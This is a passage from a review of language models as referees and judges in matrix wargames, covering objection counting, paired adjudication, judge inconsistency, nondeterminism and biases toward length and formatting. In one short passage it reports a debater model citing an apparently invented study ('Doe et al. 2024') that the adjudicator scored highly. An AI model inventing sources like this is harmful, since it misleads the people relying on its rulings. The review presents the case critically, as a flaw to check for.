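| The protesters can make clubs from scrap | Undermining | No, it repeats the objection about pipes |
| Factory walls will keep the vehicles out | Undercutting | No, because protesters who flee behind the walls have dispersed |
| Open ground lets the crowd regroup | Undercutting | Yes |
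| Crowds in other eastern cities have beaten the police | Rebutting | No, the briefing mentions riots and armed clashes there but not who won |
| Police violence will bring a bigger crowd next week | None | No, it concerns a later turn |

The objections about pipes and factory walls come from the game's own example, in which the facilitator counted the two as one. *Kazhdyy Gorod* lets players rely on reasonable assumptions, such as that trained police are more effective than untrained protesters. Other facts have to come from the briefing or from an argument that has already succeeded. The point about next week's crowd may still be useful, because the game sets aside time at the end of each turn to discuss consequences.

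The game uses the same dice-and-modifiers scheme as Mouat's guide. If all six objections count against the three reasons, the modifier is minus three and the chance of success is 17 per cent. If only the two surviving objections count, the modifier is plus one and the chance is 72 per cent. The game also lets the facilitator treat two or three weak objections as one, and combining the two surviving objections this way would raise the chance to 83 per cent.

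These checks are themselves rulings, and another referee might decide some of them differently, for example by ruling that a crowd that regroups two days later has still dispersed. The checks make the disagreement easier to find but don't remove it.

### Why a count is a poor measure

With nine objections instead of six, the modifier would be minus six and the chief would need 13 on two dice, making the plan impossible. If each objection lowers the odds by a fixed step, a fluent generator can defeat any proposal, because the number of objections depends mainly on how long the generator runs. *Kazhdyy Gorod* warns facilitators about a similar problem with players who offer a "laundry list" of trivial reasons.

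The obvious remedy is to cap either the number of arguments or their total effect. OpAnalytics describes a protocol in which each player may give only their three best reasons. The Long Game Project's rule caps the effect at three net reasons either way, or 15 percentage points. This prevents the worst results, but a model that always returns six objections to three reasons will reach the cap every time. Every plan then loses 15 points, so the objections don't help the referee tell good plans from bad ones. Limiting the number of objections works better because the generator has to choose which ones to give.

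Counting objections also ignores what each one attacks. If five objections all dispute that the protesters are unarmed, they can remove at most one of the chief's reasons, because the armoured vehicles and the open ground are unaffected. But a single fact, such as the protest having already moved to another part of the city, can defeat the whole plan.

### The quality and variety of model objections

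Researchers have measured several qualities of model-written counterarguments, but not what a referee most needs to know, which is how far an objection should lower the chance of success. In *ArgBench* (2026), three hired annotators rated replies by four open-weight models to 50 posts from ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. They used five-point scales for argumentativeness, countering and relevance, none of which measures whether the reply is true. *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes ratings for factuality and specificity, as well as opposition, relatedness and persuasiveness. An objection could score well on all of these and still hardly matter to the outcome.

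Rating replies one at a time also doesn't show whether a model keeps making the same point. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) measured both how varied the replies to offensive comments were and how convincing a reply would be to the comment's author.

The largest study of how much models' arguments vary covers opinion essays rather than counterarguments. Kim, Chang and colleagues (*Argument Collapse*, 2026) gave five leading models the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates and compared the models' main arguments with those of the 1,039 people who had answered the questions in the newspaper. Of the human arguments, 65.3 per cent had no close match in the same debate. When the researchers took one representative argument from each model, only 3.4 per cent had no close match among the other models' arguments. For example, when asked whether Americans are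 too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced roughly the same argument, that people should keep up basic hygiene but otherwise relax.

The models' arguments were more varied when the prompt asked for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. Between 45 and 82 per cent of a model's arguments were then unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still found only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The five models together found 98 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68 per cent of those that only one person had made. The models also tended to support their arguments with general, hedged points, where people gave concrete ones.

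If objections follow the same pattern, five models raising the same objection is weak evidence that it is important, because models tend to agree anyway. The models would also be most likely to miss narrow points that depend on local detail. Those points can decide a matrix game, so it is worth asking human players for objections even when a model has produced a long list.

### Scoring each challenge with its reply

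Instead of counting objections, a judge can read each one together with the defender's answer and decide which side had the better of the exchange. Giovannelli and Kent's system does this with a separate model that they call the adjudicator. It gives the challenger and the defender a score from 0 to 1 for logic and another for ethics. Evidence has no score of its own. The user chooses two weights that add up to one, and each side's total is

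Total = (logic weight × logic score) + (ethics weight × ethics score)

If the challenger's total exceeds the defender's by at least a set threshold, the critique counts as valid. If the defender leads by at least that much, the rebuttal does. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved. When a critique is valid, the defender must weaken part of its position, and the system then carries the change through a network of connected claims.

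In one exchange, a debater playing an Empiricist cited a study in which brain recordings predicted people's decisions with over 90 per cent accuracy. The challenger, a Supernaturalist, asked how the study could tell measurement noise from genuine randomness, and the Empiricist described its statistical methods. With equal weights, the challenger's total was (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.55 and the defender's was (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.55, so the verdict was "unresolved".

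The Empiricist had the higher logic score, 0.8, for describing a study by "Doe et al. (2024)". The study looks invented, since Doe is a standard placeholder name. The adjudicator restates the dispute, sets out both arguments formally and reasons about them, but it has no step for checking that a source exists. Arguments therefore need a factual check, like the one on the police chief's objections, before they are scored in pairs. Otherwise the scoring will reward made-up evidence that is stated confidently.

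Giovannelli and Kent separate the adjudicator from the debaters so that its verdicts depend on the arguments and not on who made them. The adjudicator writes no arguments, holds no position and cannot see the debaters' assigned outlooks. They also cite earlier work in which debaters without a separate judge tended to agree too soon instead of testing each other's claims. However, the same OpenAI model, o4-mini, played every role in their experiments, so although no debater judges its own arguments, all three may overlook the same errors.

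The main experiment tested three settings of the weights. The Empiricist and the Supernaturalist held ten five-round debates on free will under each setting, always from the same opening positions.

| Adjudicator's weights | Critique valid | Rebuttal valid | Unresolved | Debates won by the Empiricist | Debates won by the Supernaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 58.6% | 33.5% | 7.8% | 8 | 2 |
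| Half logic, half ethics | 63.7% | 24.5% | 11.8% | 10 | 0 |
| Ethics only | 13.5% | 13.3% | 73.2% | 2 | 9 |

(The wins in the last row add up to 11, presumably because of a tie.)

Under logic alone, the adjudicator did not uphold about two in five of the challenges. A simple count would have given those the same weight as the rest, which is a good reason to prefer pairs. Without an answer key, though, we can't tell whether the adjudicator rejected the right ones.

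The table also shows how much the rulings depend on the judge's standard. The ethics setting used Kant's moral philosophy, which treats free choice as the basis of human dignity, so the adjudicator marked the Empiricist down for doubting free will. In one ruling with equal weights, it upheld a challenge because of the ethics scores, even though it accepted that the Empiricist's evidence had answered that challenge. This would be a clear error for a plausibility judge, since an unwelcome claim can be true. A matrix game could set the ethics weight to zero or replace the ethics score with one for factual support.

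Scoring in pairs also takes more work than counting. A five-round debate between two agents, with five challenges each per round, produces 50 exchanges, which cost about two dollars with o4-mini. The number of exchanges grows roughly with the square of the number of debaters.

### Better scores or only lower ones

People are often overconfident, and asking them why they might be wrong is one of the most useful general remedies, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). The models in that study were also overconfident, averaging 88 per cent stated confidence but 79 per cent accuracy. The paper suggests that prompts for self-criticism might help models too, but does not test this.

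Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tried such a prompt on debaters. In their basic experiment, ten models held 60 three-round debates and privately stated their chance of winning after every speech. Only one side can win, so the two sides' figures should average 50 per cent. They averaged 73 per cent after the opening speeches and 83 per cent at the end, even though the models had by then read their opponents' arguments.

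The researchers then told debaters to think through why they would win and also why their opponent could. Confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67 to 70 per cent, compared with 10 or 11 points in most of the other experiments. So explicitly telling the models to consider the opposing case limited the rise in confidence, which exposure to that case had not done. But 70 per cent is still 20 points too high on average, and the experiment doesn't show whether the prompt made the models better at telling a winning position from a losing one.

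There is less evidence on judges, which have no side to defend, than on debaters. In *CLIN* (2026), Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude scored the creativity of short Persian literary texts, then commented on each other's scores and could revise their own. This did not clearly improve on the simpler methods. The result may not apply to weighing counterarguments, since creativity is very different from plausibility and another judge's score is not a counterargument.

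Judges may even favour whichever side is objecting. The model juries in Prasad and Nguyen's debates sided against the motion about 70 per cent of the time, although the researchers had tried to balance the motions. This is only weak evidence of a bias, because the motions may have been hard to defend and the juries gave different verdicts on identical debates.

A lower score is an improvement only if the first score was too high. Suppose a sound plan has a 70 per cent chance of success, a poor one has a 30 per cent chance, and a judge gives both 70. After reading objections, the judge gives both 50. Its average score is now correct, but it still can't tell the plans apart. If it had given them 65 and 35, the objections would have helped it distinguish the sound plan from the poor one.

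A test of whether counterarguments help a judge should use strong and weak arguments with known outcomes, and report whether the gap between their scores widens after the judge considers objections. It should also include a control in which the judge reads extra supporting reasons instead. If these raise every score by as much as objections lower it, the judge is mostly reacting to whichever side has more text. Few published tests of plausibility judges do this.

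### Letting the player answer

Many objections have a good answer that only the player knows, so a designer might let the player reply before the ruling. For instance, the police chief could point out that an earlier successful argument put checkpoints on every road into the zone, so the crowd could not easily regroup there. Removing the objection about regrouping raises the chance of success from 72 to 83 per cent.

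A reply can also show that an expert-sounding objection is wrong. In one of Giovannelli and Kent's debates, the Empiricist defined free will as the ability to respond to reasons and then cited evidence that people do respond to them. The Supernaturalist called this circular. The Empiricist answered that scientists normally define a thing before testing for it, as when they test a sample for water. The adjudicator gave the reply 0.8 for logic and the circularity objection 0.2.

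A player may change the argument when replying to an objection. The Supernaturalist claimed that moral responsibility implies free will. When the Empiricist pointed out that people also hold deterministic agents responsible, the Supernaturalist said the claim covered only responsibility in the sense of truly deserving blame. The adjudicator upheld the challenge because the original claim contained no such limit. A game needs a similar rule. If the chief answers an objection by saying the police only meant to clear the main road, that is a smaller action and should get its own odds.

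The main drawback is that a right of reply favours the better talker. If two officers submit the same plan, the one who thinks faster or is more fluent in the language of the game will answer more objections. A model judge may also give way to pushback that contains no new reason. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) presents a model with a rebuttal that includes its full reasoning, part of it, or only the opposing answer, and a similar design would help detect this problem. If a player's bare denial moves the odds as much as an explanation does, the reply measures assertiveness.

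Some rules could narrow the advantage. Players could reply in writing, with one or two sentences per objection, and cite only facts already established in the game. A model could draft everyone's replies to even out differences in fluency, but then the game would no longer test how well the officers can defend their own plans. There seems to be no published comparison of rulings with and without a reply, so how much any of this matters is unknown. An experimenter could start by having confident and hesitant speakers defend identical plans and measuring the difference in the resulting odds.

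## Why the same judge scores the same argument differently

A judge often gives different odds when it scores exactly the same text twice, and setting the temperature to zero removes only some of this variation. An experimenter who compares the odds for confident and hesitant speakers first needs to know how much they vary for the same text.

### How often a judge contradicts itself

Take a judge that either passes or fails an argument, and suppose it passes a particular argument with probability *p* on every run. Two runs disagree if the judge passes the argument and then fails it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or fails it and then passes it, which has the same probability. Therefore

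P(two runs disagree) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.7, the judge contradicts itself 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42). The rate is highest, at 50 per cent, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 18 per cent when *p* is 0.9 and 2 per cent when it is 0.99.

Two judges can change the same share of their verdicts on a second run even if their uncertainty is spread differently across the arguments. A judge that is certain about nine arguments in ten and equally likely to give either verdict on the tenth will change 5 per cent of its verdicts. A judge with a *p* of about 0.97 on every argument will change about the same share. A few repeat runs would reveal the first judge's unstable verdicts, but none of the second judge's verdicts is much less stable than the rest.

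### Random draws and different lines of reasoning

The random draws that pick each token come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that two copies of a model with the same text, settings and seed will write the same answer, as long as they calculate exactly the same probabilities. Some commercial services let users set a seed, but promise only to try to repeat the output.

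When a judge reasons before it gives a score, an early random choice in its reasoning can matter more than the random choice of the score itself. Suppose a judge assessing the march to Madrid starts with the good road in 40 per cent of runs, the tired troops in 30 per cent and the winter in 30 per cent. If it always concludes that the march succeeds when it starts with the road, and that the march fails when it starts with either of the others, it will predict failure in 60 per cent of runs.

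At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely token at every step, so this judge always starts with the road and always concludes that the march succeeds. This makes it perfectly consistent, even though most of its sampled runs reach a different verdict.

### Rounding, batches and temperature zero

Even with no random draws, a model on a commercial service often gives different answers to the same prompt. Computers round their numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result back to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

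The order of the additions depends on what else the server is doing. To save time, servers process requests from several users together in a batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the routines on the graphics chips split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. Horace He set out this explanation in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The main cause, he wrote, is that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

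These differences are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. At the same point in another run, it gave them 46.64 and 46.65 per cent. At temperature zero, the model therefore wrote "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

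Near-ties are rare at any one token, but a long answer has many tokens and so more chances for one to occur. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most diverged again almost at once, because the model was then continuing a different text. These differences are in wording, so two runs could diverge and still reach the same verdict.

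Yuan and colleagues tested whether the conclusions change too. They ran four small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a 30-question mathematics test, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for the two models that did not reason at length. Almost all of the variation on this test disappeared when the researchers used 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the usual 16-bit ones.

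Operators can also force the chips to add in a fixed order, but this is slow. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a batch of 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch slowed to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then rechecks it in groups of a fixed size and redoes any tokens that differ. It rechecks only the requests that need repeatable output. But someone who uses a judge through a commercial service can't install any of these fixes and has to accept whatever the provider offers.

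### Reasoning first or verdict only

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured the effect on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, as a judge comparing two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Yorke ran a fixed version of the model at temperature zero, showed it each pair in both orders, and averaged the two verdicts to get a win for one side or a tie.

Yorke ran the standard set-up three times on the same day without changing anything. On average, 21.2 per cent of the outcomes differed between two runs. The overall score moved by only about a point because most of the changes cancelled out. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one side and 49 towards the other. A designer who looked only at the average would hardly notice the problem, but it affects players because a single ruling decides each action.

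Yorke tested eight sets of instructions. With the four that had the judge reason before its verdict, 17.7 to 21.2 per cent of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2.0 to 7.0 per cent with the four that asked for the verdict alone. This fits the explanation that two runs have more chances to diverge when the judge writes a longer text.

Asking for the verdict alone raised the share of ties from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent. A judge can become more consistent just by declaring more ties, so greater consistency alone doesn't show that a judge should skip the reasoning. Yorke's shorter prompt also dropped some other instructions, including one to write a reference answer first, so the missing reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

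### Close calls

A small disturbance changes a verdict only if the judge was already close to undecided. Yorke used one run of the standard set-up to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer, then counted how often the outcome changed between the other runs. It changed in 43.4 per cent of cases where the first run was an exact tie, and in about 5 per cent where the preference was strong.

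*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern when it ran Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion, five times on the same material. Depending on how the question was phrased, only 4 to 36 per cent of the items in one dataset got exactly the same probability every time. But only about 3 per cent ever changed verdict, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

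Numerical noise also barely affects token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). An undecided judge's probabilities are therefore closer to the threshold between verdicts and also vary more.

In a matrix game, the die roll sets the threshold an argument's odds must meet to succeed, so a referee who rolls before asking for those odds can see which rulings are close enough to be worth checking.

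### A new model under the same name

The provider may also replace the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies in which commercial AI services changed substantially over time, often without telling their users. Many providers offer dated versions that are supposed to stay the same, but they retire those too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had planned to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one was withdrawn during the study.

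Updating the judge model can change its scores a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) looked at a system that scored proposals and selected the top 30 per cent. Replacing the judge, Mistral Small 3.1, with version 3.2 changed 59 per cent of the selection, although the prompts and the threshold stayed the same. The new version gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, so its scores can hardly have determined which proposals were selected.

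Updates also don't consistently make judges harsher or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models on essay marking and found that updating from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 shifted the judge's severity by 45 points in one direction, while updating from 4.5 to 4.6 shifted it by 133 points in the other. The second shift is about two-thirds of a scoring level on each of the five criteria. A correction that worked for one update could therefore increase the scoring error after the next.

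Yorke also ran the standard set-up in May and August 2026 without fixing the version. About 19 per cent of outcomes differed, which is no more than between two runs on the same day in October, so there is no sign of an update in those three months. A longer series of games could check for updates by having the judge rule again on the same set of old arguments before each session. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* describes a check of this kind that takes about 200 rulings.

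### Four measures of agreement

The flip rate is the share of items whose outcome changes between two runs. If a judge rules on 100 arguments twice with the same prompt and 12 outcomes change, the flip rate is 12 per cent. This is also the judge's noise floor. If a new prompt also changes 12 per cent of the outcomes, the new wording may have had no effect.

Some studies define the flip rate differently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. An argument that passes in 35 of 50 runs has a flip rate of 30 per cent by this definition, although two runs would disagree about 42 per cent of the time.

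Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts and allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two runs agree on 85 per cent of their verdicts, and each passes 82 per cent of the arguments. If each run passed arguments at random at that rate, both would pass the same argument 67.2 per cent of the time (0.82 × 0.82) and both would fail it 3.2 per cent of the time (0.18 × 0.18). Chance agreement is therefore 70.5 per cent, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or about 0.49. If each run had passed only half the arguments, the same 85 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. A judge can therefore have a low kappa partly because most of the arguments it is given are good.

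Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of runs and can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose one run gives three arguments 2, 3 and 5 points, and a second run gives them 2, 4 and 5. One way to measure disagreement is to average the squared differences between the runs. Here they are 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.33. To get the expected disagreement, take all 15 possible pairs of the six scores, regardless of which argument they belong to. Their squared differences average 3.8, so alpha is 1 − 0.33/3.8, or 0.91. If the second run had given the middle argument 1 point instead of 4, alpha would have been 0.76. A version of alpha that treats every difference as equally serious gives 0.62 in both cases. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8.

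The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

*The Coin Flip Judge?* supplies an example. Two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored two answers to each of 29 questions out of ten, 50 times per answer. Of the total variance in the scores, 44.7 per cent was within items, meaning that it came from rerunning the judge. In points, the variance was about 0.36 within items and 0.44 between them, which gives an ICC of 0.55. (With a more elaborate formula, the paper reports 0.58 for the first model and 0.77 for the second.)

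The answers were unusually alike, which lowers the intraclass correlation (ICC) even when a judge is not very noisy. The researcher chose pairs of similar quality, and the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4. If the variance between items had been 4, as it might be for a mixture of good and bad arguments, the same amount of noise would have given an ICC of 0.92. An ICC therefore depends on the items as well as the judge, and it may not hold for another set of items.

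### Repeat runs with sampling on

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also had the two models choose the better answer 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.3 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority verdict on the same question. The medians were much lower, at 4 and 6 per cent. The averages are higher because each model had 8 questions out of 29 on which more than 20 per cent of its verdicts differed from the majority.

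At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent. The paper attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences on the provider's servers. But the researcher also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, apparently even at temperature zero. If so, the order may have caused some of the remaining flips, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings. The models were Llama 3.1 70B (released in 2024), a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. When the models had to decide whether a summary was consistent with the original article, agreement between runs, measured by alpha, was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen. When they had to pick the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha was lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56.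 Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61 per cent of the pairs.

Haldar and Hockenmaier then turned sampling off and compared the verdicts on the summaries with people's labels. They report that accuracy fell and conclude that consistency trades off against agreement with people.

| Judge | Accuracy with sampling (average of three runs) | Standard deviation between runs | Accuracy without sampling |
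|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 2.06 | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 0.50 | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 0.32 | 79.2% |

The drops are only 0.2 to 0.7 points, and none is larger than one standard deviation, so they could easily be due to chance. The results better support the weaker claim that turning sampling off did not make the judges more accurate. Llama's answers constantly contradicted each other with sampling on and became fixed with it off, but they were still wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

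### Repeat runs at temperature zero

The largest of these studies, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. It tested 17 of the models for consistency, with three to five runs per item at temperature zero. The items came from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared, and JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between runs for seven of the models.

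| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 0.891 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.878 |

These figures are far higher than those in *Rating Roulette*, which also used conversations from MT-Bench. The clearest comparison is between two versions of Llama 70B. Llama 3.3 had an alpha of 0.954 at temperature zero, while Llama 3.1 had 0.27 in *Rating Roulette* with sampling on. The prompts also differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the sampling.

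Norman and colleagues also switched off or severely limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, to make the judges comparable. Given Yorke's results, the same models would probably be less consistent if they reasoned at length, which is how people normally use them. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were leading models at the time of the study, but their developers have since replaced them. Epstein repeated rulings with some newer models, including Claude Opus 5, in a matrix-game experiment.

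The most consistent judge in the study, Qwen 3 8B, is also one of the smallest. On JudgeBench, its agreement with the correct answers was the third-lowest of the 21 models, with a kappa of 0.29 compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of its consistency came from strongly favouring the answer in a particular position on every run.

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, all through Google's cloud service. On a set of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9 per cent. It changed its verdict at least once on roughly one item in eight, and the flip rate among those items was about 40 per cent. The other judges' flip rates ranged from 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini ranked the same group of models at the top in all ten runs, but the two Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about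 half of the comparisons between runs.

The studies disagree about which judges are most consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the most consistent of Ayyagari's four judges, but in the tests by Norman and colleagues it was slightly less consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1 had an alpha of 0.955 on MT-Bench but changed a fifth of its outcomes in Yorke's experiment. The studies used different prompts, items and amounts of reasoning, so a game designer has to measure a model's flip rate with the game's own prompt and arguments rather than rely on a published rate.

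## How order, length, wording and rhetoric change a score

Random variation mostly cancels out over many rulings, but a bias shifts a judge's odds in the same direction every time. If a judge adds ten points to any argument with bullet points, the argument's average over a hundred runs will still be ten points too high, and a player who writes that way will have an advantage all game.

To test for a bias, an experimenter changes one feature of the text without changing its substance and has the judge rule on both versions. The direction in which rulings change matters as well as the number that change. Suppose a judge rules on 100 arguments in plain prose, then on the same arguments in bullet points, and 20 rulings change from fail to pass while four change from pass to fail. If judging the plain versions a second time changes five rulings each way, noise could account for about ten of the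 24 changes, but it could not explain why five times as many rulings changed to pass as to fail.

### Order, length and formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran tests of this kind on five judges from 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared two answers with the same substance, so the right verdict was always a tie.

- **Order:** the two answers were identical.
- **Length:** one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts.
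- **Formatting:** one answer was plain prose, and the other had the same content in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type.

The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the first, longer or formatted answer, minus the share on which it picked the other one. A judge that picked the formatted answer in 88 per cent of pairs and the plain one in 12 per cent would score 0.76.

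| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The score for order was at most 0.04 for every judge, but the test used two identical answers, which are easy to recognise as a tie. Order may matter more when the answers differ and are about equally good. Soumik cites another 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges tended to answer "A" regardless of the pair. A designer can check for this by swapping the two arguments and seeing whether the verdict changes. A matrix-game judge usually rules on one argument at a time, so the designer can instead swap the order of the reasons and objections.

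Formatting had the largest effect on most of the judges. To find out whether Markdown simply makes an answer easier to read, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it on 73 to 97 per cent of the same pairs, and GPT-4o on 53 per cent. The sample is small, but most of the judges chose Markdown much more often than the people did.

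An answer's format and style can also change the verdict. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University. On average, rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6 per cent of verdicts, using a professional tone reversed 15.4 per cent, and adding technical jargon reversed 8.3 per cent. The article doesn't report how many verdicts changed when the researchers reran the judges on unchanged answers, so some of these reversals, especially those for jargon, may be noise.

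Three of Soumik's five judges favoured padded answers. Claude preferred shorter answers by a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. In a further 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer to about 40 per cent of its length, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges picked the longer answer at least 88 per cent of the time, so they can evidently recognise a complete answer.

Newer judges also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked one another's answers to 620 questions from doctors. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight, after allowing for which model wrote it. A longer medical answer may cover more of what a doctor needs to know, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length as the padding test does.

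### What the corrections gained

Soumik compared a basic prompt with eight corrections. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the labels with the basic prompt and with two of the corrections. The "reasoning" correction asks for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The "combined" correction adds a scoring guide and runs the judge with the answers in both orders, declaring a tie if the two verdicts disagree. In MT-Bench, the labels are people's preferences. In LLMBar, one answer in each pair is clearly better, but the other has some superficial appeal.

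| Judge | MT-Bench, basic | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, basic | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
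| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |

On MT-Bench, the combined correction raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini Flash's by 7.5, but made no clear difference to Gemini Pro or GPT-4o. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's score by 13 points. Much of the harm probably comes from the rule that conflicting verdicts count as a tie. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so the judge loses a point whenever it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Running the judge in both orders alone lowered the scores of Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama by 6.5 to 11.1 points. A matrix-game referee can avoid this problem by averaging the odds from the two orders.

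Claude improved most with the combined correction even though its bias towards Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, so the gains did not come from removing that bias. Asking only for reasoning lowered the bias to 0.49, which is still large. No correction reduced the effect of length in every judge. Soumik's simplest recommendation for formatting is to give all the answers the same format before the judge reads them, which a game's software could easily do.

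A judge model may also contain better information than its verdict reflects. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) looked for this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a preference from a model's internal activity. On one benchmark, the judges' verdicts were right 62 per cent of the time, or 68 per cent after averaging over both orders, while the best probes reached 91 per cent. On JudgeBench, the verdicts scored 52 per cent and the probes only 55. Probes are trained on labelled examples, so some of their success may come from the labels rather than from information already in the judge.

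### The wording of the instructions

Changing the judge's instructions can change a score even when the argument stays the same. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested three small edits to scoring prompts, which were introducing typing errors, adding line breaks, and replacing five verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Seven judges, run at temperature zero, scored the same material with the original prompt and each edited version.

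Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the student. Here the four versions of the prompt act as the questions, and the texts being scored act as the students. The method estimates a single hidden quality for each text, which is the same under all four versions, and how good a text has to be to earn each score under each version.

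To measure consistency, Choi and colleagues calculated how much hidden quality varied among texts that got the same score. Suppose this variance averages 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.22 under the four versions. The mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is about 0.014. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives 0.07, which they would count as consistent because it is no more than 0.10.

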